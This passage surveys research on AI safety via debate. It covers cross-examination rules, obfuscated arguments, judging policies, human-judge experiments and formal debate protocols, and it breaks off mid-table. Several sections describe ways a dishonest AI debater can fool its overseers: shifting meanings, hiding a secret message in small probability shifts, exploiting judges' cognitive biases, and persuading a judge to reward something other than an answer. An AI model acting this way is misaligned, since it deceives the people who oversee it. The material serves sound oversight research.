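Asking judges to choose the better answer also makes the decision depend on their values, because a debater can argue that choosing one answer would have better consequences. Exactly what judges should decide is still disputed.

### Cross-examination

Short statements are often ambiguous, and recursion makes the ambiguity easier to exploit. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't imply a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but there is no increase. When either step was attacked, the debater could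 switch to the meaning that made it true. An honest opponent had trouble explaining this in 250 characters to a judge new to the subject.

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent about a statement the opponent made. The copy is saved at the moment the opponent wrote the statement, so it has no information about what happened afterwards. The exchange takes place outside the main debate, and the judge doesn't have to spend time on it unless a debater quotes it.

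Barnes and colleagues show how the rules work together on the toy question of how many prime numbers there are up to 20. Suppose Alice defends the correct answer, eight, and Bob defends nine.

1. Bob claims that five of the primes are no greater than 10 and that the other four lie between 10 and 20. Alice objects that only four are no greater than 10. Bob challenges the objection, so the next round is about primes up to 10.
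2. Bob now claims that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Before objecting, Alice asks a copy of Bob, saved just after he wrote this, exactly which numbers "between" covers. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10.
3. Alice objects that only one prime, 7, fits that definition. This becomes the subject of the final round, and she quotes the copy's answer.
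4. The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10, finds one prime and rules for Alice. Bob loses the whole debate, although the judge never counted the primes up to 20.

If the copy had said that 5 was included, Alice would have attacked Bob's addition instead, because he would have been counting 5 twice.

This only works if the copy cannot find out which attack Alice is planning. If Bob answered for himself, he would exclude 5 when she attacked the addition and include it when she attacked the count. Copies that could talk to Bob or each other would agree on the same convenient answer. If an isolated copy sticks to one definition, Alice knows which claim to attack. If its answers vary, she can ask several copies the same question and show the judge the contradiction. If a copy refuses to commit, she can quote its evasive answer.

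Barnes first considered having debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate, but there were far too many possible lines of argument. The idea of questioning an earlier version came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory.

An operator can easily make isolated copies of an AI system by saving the model's state and running it again. If both debaters are copies of one model and share its internal activity, Alice can also predict what Bob's copies will answer. But the arrangement rewards Bob for being unpredictable to Alice while agreeing with his own copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must choose the same move but have no secret way to coordinate. They thought the game might have no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

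People cannot be copied, so the team devised two substitutes. One is backtracking. If Bob's answer surprises Alice, the debate goes back to the point where he made the statement, he commits to a definition, and they replay from there. A player who expects to lose could backtrack forever, so backtracking depends on good faith.

The other substitute uses teams of two. Bob's partner waits outside, then reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the question independently. In the 2019 version, Alice's partner had to guess which of the two answers came from Bob's partner, and a correct guess won the debate for Alice's team. The researchers had not tested this rule. A reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of persuading the judge should challenge at once. In the 2020 version, the partner only answers the questions,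 which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

### Obfuscated arguments

All these rules assume the honest debater can find the opponent's mistake. An obfuscated argument breaks this assumption because it is long and has a flaw that neither debater can locate efficiently. Barnes came across one while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was fairly sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Playing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue the pressure was higher in one pipe. As the honest debater, she thought this was wrong but couldn't say which step.

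Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Alice says it has smaller factors, and she can prove this with a mathematical test that does not find them. Bob says it has none. If it had any, at least one would be no larger than its square root, so Bob splits the candidates up to that point into two ranges that seem equally likely to contain a factor. He claims that the lower range contains none and that the upper range contains none.

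Alice knows that one of these claims is false, but she doesn't know which, because reliably picking the right range would amount to factoring the number. She has to guess, and Bob divides the chosen range the same way in the next round. He escapes with probability 1/2 after one round, 7/8 after three and 1,023/1,024 after ten. Reaching a range small enough for the judge to check would take hundreds more rounds, and the judge would then almost certainly find no factor in it. Alice is also penalized for every choice and almost never reaches the error that would make up for the penalties.

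The same construction works in formal logic for any false conclusion *F*. Bob picks a statement *A* that seems about 50 percent likely to be true and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If Alice attacks "*A*", Bob picks another uncertain statement *B* and claims "if *B*, then *A*" and "if 'if *B*, then *A*' is true, then *A*". If *A* is false, exactly one of the new claims is false, and which one depends on whether *B* is true. Bob can defend "if *A*, then *F*" in the same way. The number of claims doubles at each level, but only one is ever false.

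How well random narrowing works depends on how many errors the argument contains. In another example from Barnes and colleagues, Bob slightly overstates a count and spreads the excess evenly over many small intervals. Each time Alice must choose half of the intervals blindly, she leaves about half of the errors behind, so eight errors last about three rounds. Narrowing can therefore expose a short argument, or one that would need many mistakes to reach a false conclusion, but not a long argument that a single mistake can ruin.

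The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Bob can reply that Alice's proof must contain an error he can't find. Every step the judge examines in Alice's argument is correct, but so is almost every step in Bob's. In an honest argument that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for a physics question, the first 30 or so claims covered less than half of the argument, and the largest disagreement over a final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100 and 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

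The researchers did not expect the RSA-2048 example to make debate fail. A judge could learn that checking Alice's proof is much easier than finding the factors, so Bob's failure to find a mistake in it is good evidence that there isn't one. The physics examples worried them more, because the obfuscated arguments had no similarly obvious feature for a judge to go by. An expert may feel that an argument takes an unnatural route, but this feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify step by step to a layperson.

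One reader suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other and demand support for any unsupported sentence. The team replied that this was close to how it expected to run debate in practice, but that it would work only for arguments short enough to write out in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* later gave a formal answer that depends on extra assumptions about the arguments.

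### The evidence from the trials

Neither account reports how many debates took place, how often the judges were right, or whether any set of rules reached the 90 percent target. The team changed the rules quickly and did most of the testing itself. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a "slightly strong word" for the work.

A single debater who repeatedly gets away with changing the meaning of "the iceberg" is enough to show that a rule has a loophole. But showing that cross-examination closes the loophole would take many debates against people determined to get around it, and Barnes and colleagues reported only that it seemed promising in several practical examples. The judges were also told, correctly, that one side was honest, which is help they would not have in real use.

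The team planned a harder test. In August 2020, Barnes published *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, an advertisement for people skilled in physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour, and selected judges would have five minutes to assess the final round. Barnes expected practised honest debaters to win if they understood why their answer was good. The team would run a small pilot first, then add more participants or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The update four months later contains no results from such a contest and concentrates on obfuscated arguments instead.

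The people who found obfuscation also relied mostly on their own judgement in calling it a practical threat. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. But when a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly demonstrated the problem by experiment and that others need not be convinced, although she was pessimistic herself. The danger may be greater than the physics trials indicated, because people are not naturally good at inventing such arguments and a trained model might be.

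Barnes's 2020 work still influenced later debate research at the AI company Anthropic. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) lists it among the main sources for that research.

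## What the judge should decide, and how people judge in practice

The OpenAI team asked its judges to accept whatever both debaters agreed on, which is not how people normally weigh an argument. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (July 2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski looked at what happens when judges follow more natural policies. He wanted a policy that makes the truth the best choice for fully trained debaters and also rewards progress while they are still bad at debating. It also had to be one that people could bring themselves to follow at both stages.

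In his test case, people cannot add more than two numbers but want AI systems to add lists of any length. Debate should make this possible by splitting the list. Suppose the numbers are 14, 11, 9, 16, 8, 12, 15 and 6, which add up to 91, and a dishonest debater says 92. To support this, the debater claims that the first four make 50 and the last four make 42. The opponent disputes the 42, so the debater has to split that as well, perhaps into 20 for the 8 and 12, and 22 for the 15 and 6. The judge can see that 15 and 6 make 21. The disputed part halves with each split, so a list of 1,024 numbers takes nine splits to reach a pair.

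If the judge follows the obvious policy of ruling for whichever side currently seems more likely to be right, debaters have little reason to split the list early in training. Neither side is reliable yet, so a debater's claim that half the list sums to 50 gives the judge no evidence that it does, and catching one debater in a false sum is poor evidence that the other's total is right. The judge may therefore fail to rule against the debater who lied. Late in training, the debater who answers first nearly always tells the truth, so the judge believes that answer and ignores whether it survives the opponent's attacks.

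Another policy, from competitive school debates, is to count a claim as true unless someone refutes it, and to count the refutation as good unless someone refutes that. Demski quickly rejected this because it rewards whoever speaks last.

He had more hope for a rule under which the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. But under that rule, the safest strategy is to say very little. In Demski's parody, one debater answers 92 and refuses to elaborate. The other answers 91 and gives 50 and 41 for the two halves. The first debater calls this a lie without saying where the mistake is, and wins, because the judge can't check the halves and has learned to trust whoever answers first.

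### Judging by the time that remains

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied in Demski's discussion thread with a rule that depends on how much of the debate is left. Together with the recursion rule that OpenAI was already using, it works like this:

1. If no rounds remain, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said.
2. If *N* + 1 rounds remain and neither debater challenges anything, the judge answers as if each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of *N* rounds.
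3. If a debater challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement with one round fewer, and the judge decides on that basis alone.

In the number example, the judge can check a pair directly. An unchallenged claim about four numbers is credible because the opponent could have forced a split into pairs. Likewise, an unchallenged claim about eight is credible because the opponent could have forced a split into fours. The debater who says 92 and nothing more now loses, since Christiano would rule for a debater who justifies an answer over one who neither justifies an answer nor challenges the other's justification.

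Christiano granted that the second step relies on an assumption that is false early in training, when debaters overlook mistakes they could have attacked. Even after training, a judge can conclude from silence only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He wrote that what a judge can infer from two conflicting answers that would both survive *N* rounds was "basically the open research question". He didn't think this uncertainty was delaying the trials. Judges were told to treat both answers as reasonable, and the debater whose arguments were simple enough to settle in the available time usually won.

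Demski still worried that debaters who know when the debate will end could make indefensible claims in the last round, slightly less indefensible ones in the round before, and so on. He suggested ending debates at random, so that every statement faces the same expected amount of scrutiny. Under Christiano's rule, such claims should gain a debater little, because with no rounds left the judge believes only what already seems evident. The drawback is that true claims made at the end don't count for much either.

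Demski also worried about circular arguments too long for the debate to expose, and about chains of reasoning with a flaw deeper than the debate could reach. Christiano replied that a judge who reaches the bottom of such an argument should still be very unsure, and should carry that uncertainty back to the original claim. This keeps the judge from accepting a bad argument, but it counts equally against an honest argument of the same length, which is the problem with obfuscated arguments.

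A judge who understands the rules can also use them to guess who is lying. If one debater answers first and the other must answer differently, a skilled first debater will give the true answer, and the second will have to defend a false one. The judge can then believe whoever answered first, as the trained judges in the 2026 image experiments mostly did. Having both answer at once removes this clue, but two copies of one model will often give the same answer, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. In the same thread, Rohin Shah proposed discarding identical answers and sampling again, while Vanessa Kosoy preferred yes-or-no questions with assigned sides. Demski thought Kosoy's approach largely solved the problem, although many questions have no honest yes-or-no answer.

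Demski relayed a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant that the two sides defend answers to entirely different questions, with the judge deciding which side argued better. This prevents the two sides from giving the same answer, but the debaters learn only to defend claims they are given. To get a weather forecast, a user would have to ask a debater to defend an odd claim, such as "I will convince you that the best forecast is the first one I mention."

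### Offering the judge something better than an answer

All of these rules assume that the judge will follow them. Joe Collman (2021), in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, argues that a judge who cares about consequences eventually won't, because a sufficiently capable debater can offer something the judge values more than an answer. His argument runs as follows:

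1. Whatever the official question, a judge who cares about consequences is really deciding which verdict would be best for the world.
2. Once enough is at stake, the judge acts on that and ignores the instruction to pick the better answer.
3. With perfectly skilled debaters, enough is always at stake, because they could use the same few lines to convey information of enormous value.
4. The most valuable information usually has nothing to do with the question.
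5. The judge has already read this information and can use it even if it loses. But making it win trains the debaters to provide more like it, and this future benefit persuades the judge.

In Collman's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4. Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and argues convincingly that rewarding him would be best for the world. He could also write "4" before his plan, but if answers have a length limit, every character he uses for arithmetic takes the place of something more useful.

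Several readers thought the judge could pick "4" and still use Bob's plan. Collman replied with an example in which the question is when to have lunch. Alice says that the building is on fire, and Bob says that one o'clock would be best. Hardly anyone would reward Bob, and a judge who did would be worrying. The example is persuasive because the fire is urgent and lunch is trivial. If the question were whether a new drug is safe, ignoring it could do much more harm. Collman himself expects the case for following the rules to prevail when the alternative isn't much more valuable than a direct answer.

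He also considers whether the judge could follow the rules now and ask for the valuable information later. He replies that delay does serious harm. By his rough estimate, the expansion of the universe carries about two stars per second beyond humanity's reach, and each second of delay in reducing the risk of extinction does far more harm in expectation. A judge may find this unconvincing, but the debater can look for a better argument. Even a cautious judge might prefer a suggestion for making the debate protocol safer to the answer "4".

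Another objection is that rewarding Bob would ruin the system as a way of answering questions, so a judge who cares about consequences has good reason to reward Alice. Collman finds this plausible, but he thinks it better supports a judge who sometimes rewards the direct answer and sometimes the more valuable one. On an unimportant question, a debater could argue that the damage is small.

One commenter argued that if rewarding Bob is a mistake, a sensible judge won't do it, and if it isn't a mistake, there is no problem. Collman replied that the problem is telling the two cases apart. If well-behaved debaters sometimes ignore a question for good reasons, a user can't treat an ignored question as a warning that a debater is manipulating the judge. This is the most practical form of his worry, and it doesn't depend on any view about stars.

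Most of the fixes he considers only delay the problem. The operators could use human-judged answers only for training and never act on them, but Bob's argument was already about training. They could look for a judge who always obeys rules, though a strong debater might talk that person out of it. They could add a third AI system to argue for following the rules, but if its argument were reliably persuasive, the debaters would already have expected it and answered the question. Judges who see only a short local dispute, as in recursive debate, should be harder to sway, because they would read the conclusion that they should break the rules without the argument for it.

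Restricting answers to a fixed set removes the problem in practice, because Bob can't include his plan in his answer. But the system can then no longer point out that a question rests on a misunderstanding.

Collman was more than 99 percent confident that the problem arises under optimal play, but only about 70 percent confident that it has no trivial fix and cannot safely be ignored. He had no experiment to test this and asked readers to suggest one. Studies that make the judge choose between two fixed answers cannot show whether he was right, because they leave out the option he was worried about.

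### What else a transcript conveys

A judge who follows the rules and reaches the right verdict still reads many other things along the way. Collman expected the best debaters to fill transcripts with valuable claims, supporting each one only until a new claim was worth more than further support for the old one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a mathematical account of a related problem. A debater can usually win in many ways, and it can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question.

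Suppose a bridge is unsafe and two AIs debate whether it is. The debater arguing that it is unsafe also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove its case using only evidence that also points to poor maintenance. The verdict would be correct and every statement accurate, but nobody would have debated what caused the damage.

Holland and colleagues study this in a formal version of debate with cross-examination. The debaters work through a long computation that the judge couldn't carry out. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next bit is a 1, and the opponent can stop the debate by disputing the report. The judge then estimates that one probability by sampling. Since everyone works with estimates, the judge has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a debater can use these to hide a message. A debater who knows some unrelated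 fact can shift every report up by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and down by Δ if it is false.

How large a shift Δ can go unpunished depends on *d*, which grows with how strongly errors in single steps can affect the final result. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the debater's chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's true probability of returning 1. Meanwhile, the information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until the fact is fully revealed.

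This can be slow. In the protocol, *d* is at least 150, so the largest shift the guarantee covers is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. That is much longer than any debate a person would read, although the formal steps are single bits, and a debater arguing in ordinary language has far more freedom to choose what to mention.

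As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over many recent steps as well as the error in a single step. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, but a constant shift does not. Averaging over 256 steps catches a shift of 1/(16*d*). When the claim is true, an unbiased debater still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while one who keeps shifting reports by that much wins less than 1 percent of the time. The judge has to do more checking, and the test catches only persistent shifts in one direction. A debater could keep the average near zero by pushing some reports up and others down in a pattern known to a reader.

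These theorems concern debaters with a hidden aim, and no experiment has yet shown that trained models have one. The mathematics measures how much a transcript reveals, but not whether this harms anyone. Learning that a bridge was badly maintained, for example, might be useful. In practice, it matters whether people use only the verdict or also read the transcript. If a model judges the debate and the operator keeps only the verdict, nothing else in the transcript reaches a person. If people read the transcript to find out why an answer failed, as Kovařík suggested, they have good reason to believe the claims that decided the debate. But the debate does not test the choice of examples, the emphasis or the side remarks in the same way, because an opponent who can win without disputing them has no reason to do so.

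### People judging unfamiliar claims

Two experiments from October 2026 tested how well people judge debates. Participants read a finished debate between two AI systems and chose the side they thought was right. Neither experiment used the elaborate rules above.

Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up on the idea. In one debate, the honest side cited Concorde, which entered commercial service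 in 1976, as proof that such aircraft worked. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with assigned sides. Each wrote three speeches of at most 100 words, at the same time as its opponent. The researchers recruited human judges online and first asked them what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They kept the numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. The judges then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate and chose again. A separate group questioned a lone adviser, who defended the true statement for some of them and the false one for others.

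| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate (92 judges) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy (80 judges) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate moved 19 of the 92 people from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned an adviser, 16 improved and 18 got worse, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Average confidence rose less in the debate group, from 58 to 68.

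The improvement is real but small in absolute terms. The debate group started below the level of guessing, and coin tosses could plausibly produce its score after the debate, 53 correct out of 92. People who began with a false general belief went from 20.0 to 44.4 percent correct, so most of them still chose the wrong statement. Random answers after the debate would also have raised that group's score, but they would have lowered the score of people who began with a true belief, and their score rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. More confident judges were also right more often. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61.3 percent chose correctly, compared with 75.0 percent of the roughly one in four who gave a confidence of 85 or more.

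The results for AI judges are more mixed than the paper's title implies. Only GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant margin in the table, and Gemma, a small open model, fell to about the level of guessing. But all five larger models ended up far more accurate than the human judges. These models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from the debates. When Carro and colleagues instructed judge models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, debate improved overall accuracy from 53.8 to 60.9 percent for GPT-4o and from 50.3 to 60.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4. A model told what to believe may be following its instructions instead of weighing the arguments, so these results are weak evidence about how models revise their own beliefs.

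### Rhetoric aimed at known biases

The debaters in that study argued plainly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a side could gain an advantage by appealing to known weaknesses in human judgement. In four short detective stories with known solutions, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the case, made its argument and gave a rebuttal. Both could interpret the facts as they liked but were told not to invent any.

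The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways: making them longer, filling them with professional-sounding jargon, building them on common fallacies such as the false dilemma, or changing when information appeared so that an early impression would stick. The side they helped accused the real culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Including the four unaltered debates, there were 68 in total. Each of the 369 participants read one debate but not the story, and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

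The rewriting moved judgements towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None of these was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment can't show which technique works best or whether each works at all. Only 30 percent of participants could tell afterwards which side had used such a technique. Participants who could tell had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others.

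Two design choices probably made the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way, so participants never saw the rhetoric that failed this test. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged. An opponent in a live debate could have pointed out the false dilemma or explained the jargon, and the theory relies on such replies. The experiment therefore shows that people are susceptible to these techniques when nobody answers them, which is a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests. However, the debaters were only following written instructions, and debaters trained against human judges could find more effective techniques than these four.

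Participants named the real culprit 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when the accuser spoke second. This difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order, because each story kept the same order throughout, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. If the order did cause it, the first speaker had a large advantage, which is the opposite of Demski's worry about the last word.

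Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence chose correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on other things such as motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence and to whether each side has answered the other. They didn't test the checklists, and the participants who focused on physical evidence may simply have been more careful readers.

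### Panels of judges

Using several judges reduces only some kinds of mistake. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Geoffrey Irving, 2025) distinguishes random noise, which a protocol can overcome by collecting more human judgements, from systematic error, which needs a separate remedy. If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time, but voting doesn't help when the same trick fools all three.

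Carro and colleagues tested voting by recombining answers they already had into 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 percent and 65.3 percent, and the second was the highest accuracy in the human experiments. Most of the increase came from reading the debate. After the debate, a simple majority did barely better than individual readers in the overlapping pool, 61.3 percent of whom were right.

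The averages also hide a large difference between groups. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86.1 percent of the time in groups where most members had started with a true belief about the general topic, but only 44.4 percent of the time where most had started with a false one. Voting did not remove this systematic error. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room did not help either. In all-human groups, 63.0 percent of judges were right after reading the debate and 62.2 percent after talking about it.

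When researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold different beliefs and had them judge as a panel, voting produced no significant improvement, and seven judges were not reliably better than three. Requiring three judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, because judges in the minority tended to give way even when they were right. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, outnumbered judges with a true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8 percent of the time, while those with a false belief adopted it 17.7 percent of the time.

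After discussion, the accuracy of seven judges based on several different models rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. The judges based on different models also played roles with different ages, backgrounds and other personal characteristics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the roles.

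## Debate rules with mathematical guarantees

None of the methods so far, such as cross-examination, checklists and panels of judges, came with a proof that the honest debater wins. Theorists can prove this, but only for a game that leaves nothing to interpretation. They turn a yes-or-no question into a computation, which is a fixed series of small steps, and the debaters make claims about those steps. The judge can carry out only a small part of the computation, and the rules specify which part it checks and how the result decides the winner.

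Irving and colleagues gave the first such result in their 2018 paper, replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one debater supplies a solution, this judge can settle any question whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether a Sudoku can be completed. If a second debater can reply, the judge can also settle claims that some move works whatever the opponent does. Each further turn adds one more "there is a move" or "for every reply" to the claims the judge can settle.

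Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns may also grow polynomially, perfect play by the debaters gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes working out the best moves in many board games and counting the prime numbers below an enormous limit.

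### From a nested claim to one fact

Suppose seven stones lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Alice claims that the player who starts can always win. Spelled out, there is a first move such that for every reply there is a second move such that for every reply, and so on, the starter takes the last stone. The stones can run out in 21 different ways, but the debaters play only one game:

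1. Alice takes one stone, leaving six.
2. Bob takes two, leaving four.
3. Alice takes one, leaving three.
4. Bob takes one, leaving two.
5. Alice takes both.

The judge only has to check that the moves were legal and that Alice took the last stone. Bob would have lost with any other replies too, because Alice can always leave a multiple of three. If she had made the same claim about six stones, Bob could have used this strategy against her. With 100 stones there are more than 10²⁰ possible games, but a debate still takes at most 100 moves.

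The judge may not need to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge has to read. In their simplest case, the computation is a circuit of gates that each combine two inputs into one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob named, its output and its two inputs, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

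These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range and in each half, and Bob has to know which half she miscounted. Finding the error may take him far more work than Alice needed to lie, as it does with obfuscated arguments. Irving and colleagues described the PSPACE result as an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve all such problems.

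### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater may do little more work than the computation itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge must do far less.

These debate rules also let the computation include steps that need human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. The theory treats this judgement as a black box, which anyone can query but nobody can see inside. Computer scientists knew how a single untrusted system can prove the result of a huge computation to a checker with little computing power, but their main theorems fail when the computation contains a black box. Having two systems compete avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026)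 shows that one system is enough if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements were wrong, or if the black box has a special algebraic structure.

The simplest doubly-efficient protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including the final answer.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, using only the earlier results it depends on and at most one human judgement. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

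Alice has to write down every step of the computation, so she can't obfuscate. If her answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself. For a computation with a million steps, each honest debater does roughly a million steps of work and the judge checks one.

People often disagree, so a second version allows for uncertain judgements. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to collect studies, discard those with a clear methodological flaw and analyse the rest. Alice discards one study and says there is a 75 percent chance that a person would find such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has such a flaw. Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to 75 percent, and otherwise Bob wins.

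Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation, so the guarantee depends on a number *K*. If no probability is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must be off by at most *K* points. An honest Alice then wins at least 60 percent of the time when the answer is yes, and a dishonest Alice wins at most 40 percent of the time when the answer is no. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap.

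The number of human judgements depends on *K* but not on the length of the computation, and it can still be very large. With the constants in the proof and *K* equal to 1, the judge has to detect a discrepancy of 1/600, and settling one objection takes about 20 million human answers. A more careful proof might reduce this considerably, but the theorem describes how the number of judgements grows and does not predict how many an experiment would need.

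Brown-Cohen and colleagues also specify how to use the outcome. During training, human raters answer the judge's questions, while the debaters rely on their own predictions of what people would say. Once the system is in use, the debate still runs, but without people, and the user trusts Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object. The finished product must therefore include a trained critic, which the 2018 design did not need.

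The main restriction is that a complete argument that people could check must exist, and Alice must write it out. A programmer working under these rules would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Requiring the complete argument gives up the main attraction of recursive debate. The proof also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are not systematically wrong.

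### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* brings recursion back but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
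3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. Together these imply a new probability for the claim itself. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that sub-claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. The judge's verdict then replaces Bob's new probability.

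Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, and Alice receives a small initial reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the OpenAI team's rules, Bob would have had to find it. Here he can instead say that the main claim is false and that each sub-claim has a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice then has to find his mistake. She will probably pick a true sub-claim, where Bob is off by only 10 points. If she obfuscates in the same way again, he will be off by about one point in the next round, so he loses almost nothing by not knowing which sub-claim is false.

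Bob can also use this reply against an honest proof. If all ten steps are correct, he can still say that one is wrong, without committing to which, and give each a 90 percent chance of being correct. Alice can pick any step and show that it is correct, but this exposes an error of only 10 percentage points in Bob's estimate. The stakes would have to grow tenfold each round to compensate, which would make the reward for the initial answer tiny by comparison. The protocol therefore works well only when an argument doesn't depend on every one of its parts.

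### How stable an argument has to be

The theory measures this dependence with a number ρ, the argument's sensitivity. If Bob misjudges each sub-claim by at most one percentage point, his implied probability for the main claim is off by at most ρ percentage points. An argument is stable if ρ is small.

Suppose people accept a claim when most of 99 published studies support it, and Alice says that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If Bob gives each study a 2 percent chance of being wrong, then 1.32 of them are wrong on average, which can lower the claim's probability by at most 1.32/17, or 7.8 points. If only 50 studies support the claim, one wrong study is enough to overturn the majority. Bob can then give each study the same 2 percent chance of being wrong, but arrange the errors so that exactly one study is always wrong, which lowers the claim's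 probability from 100 percent to zero.

| Alice's argument | Parts that must be wrong to overturn it | Sensitivity ρ | Largest effect of 2-point errors |
|---|---|---|---|
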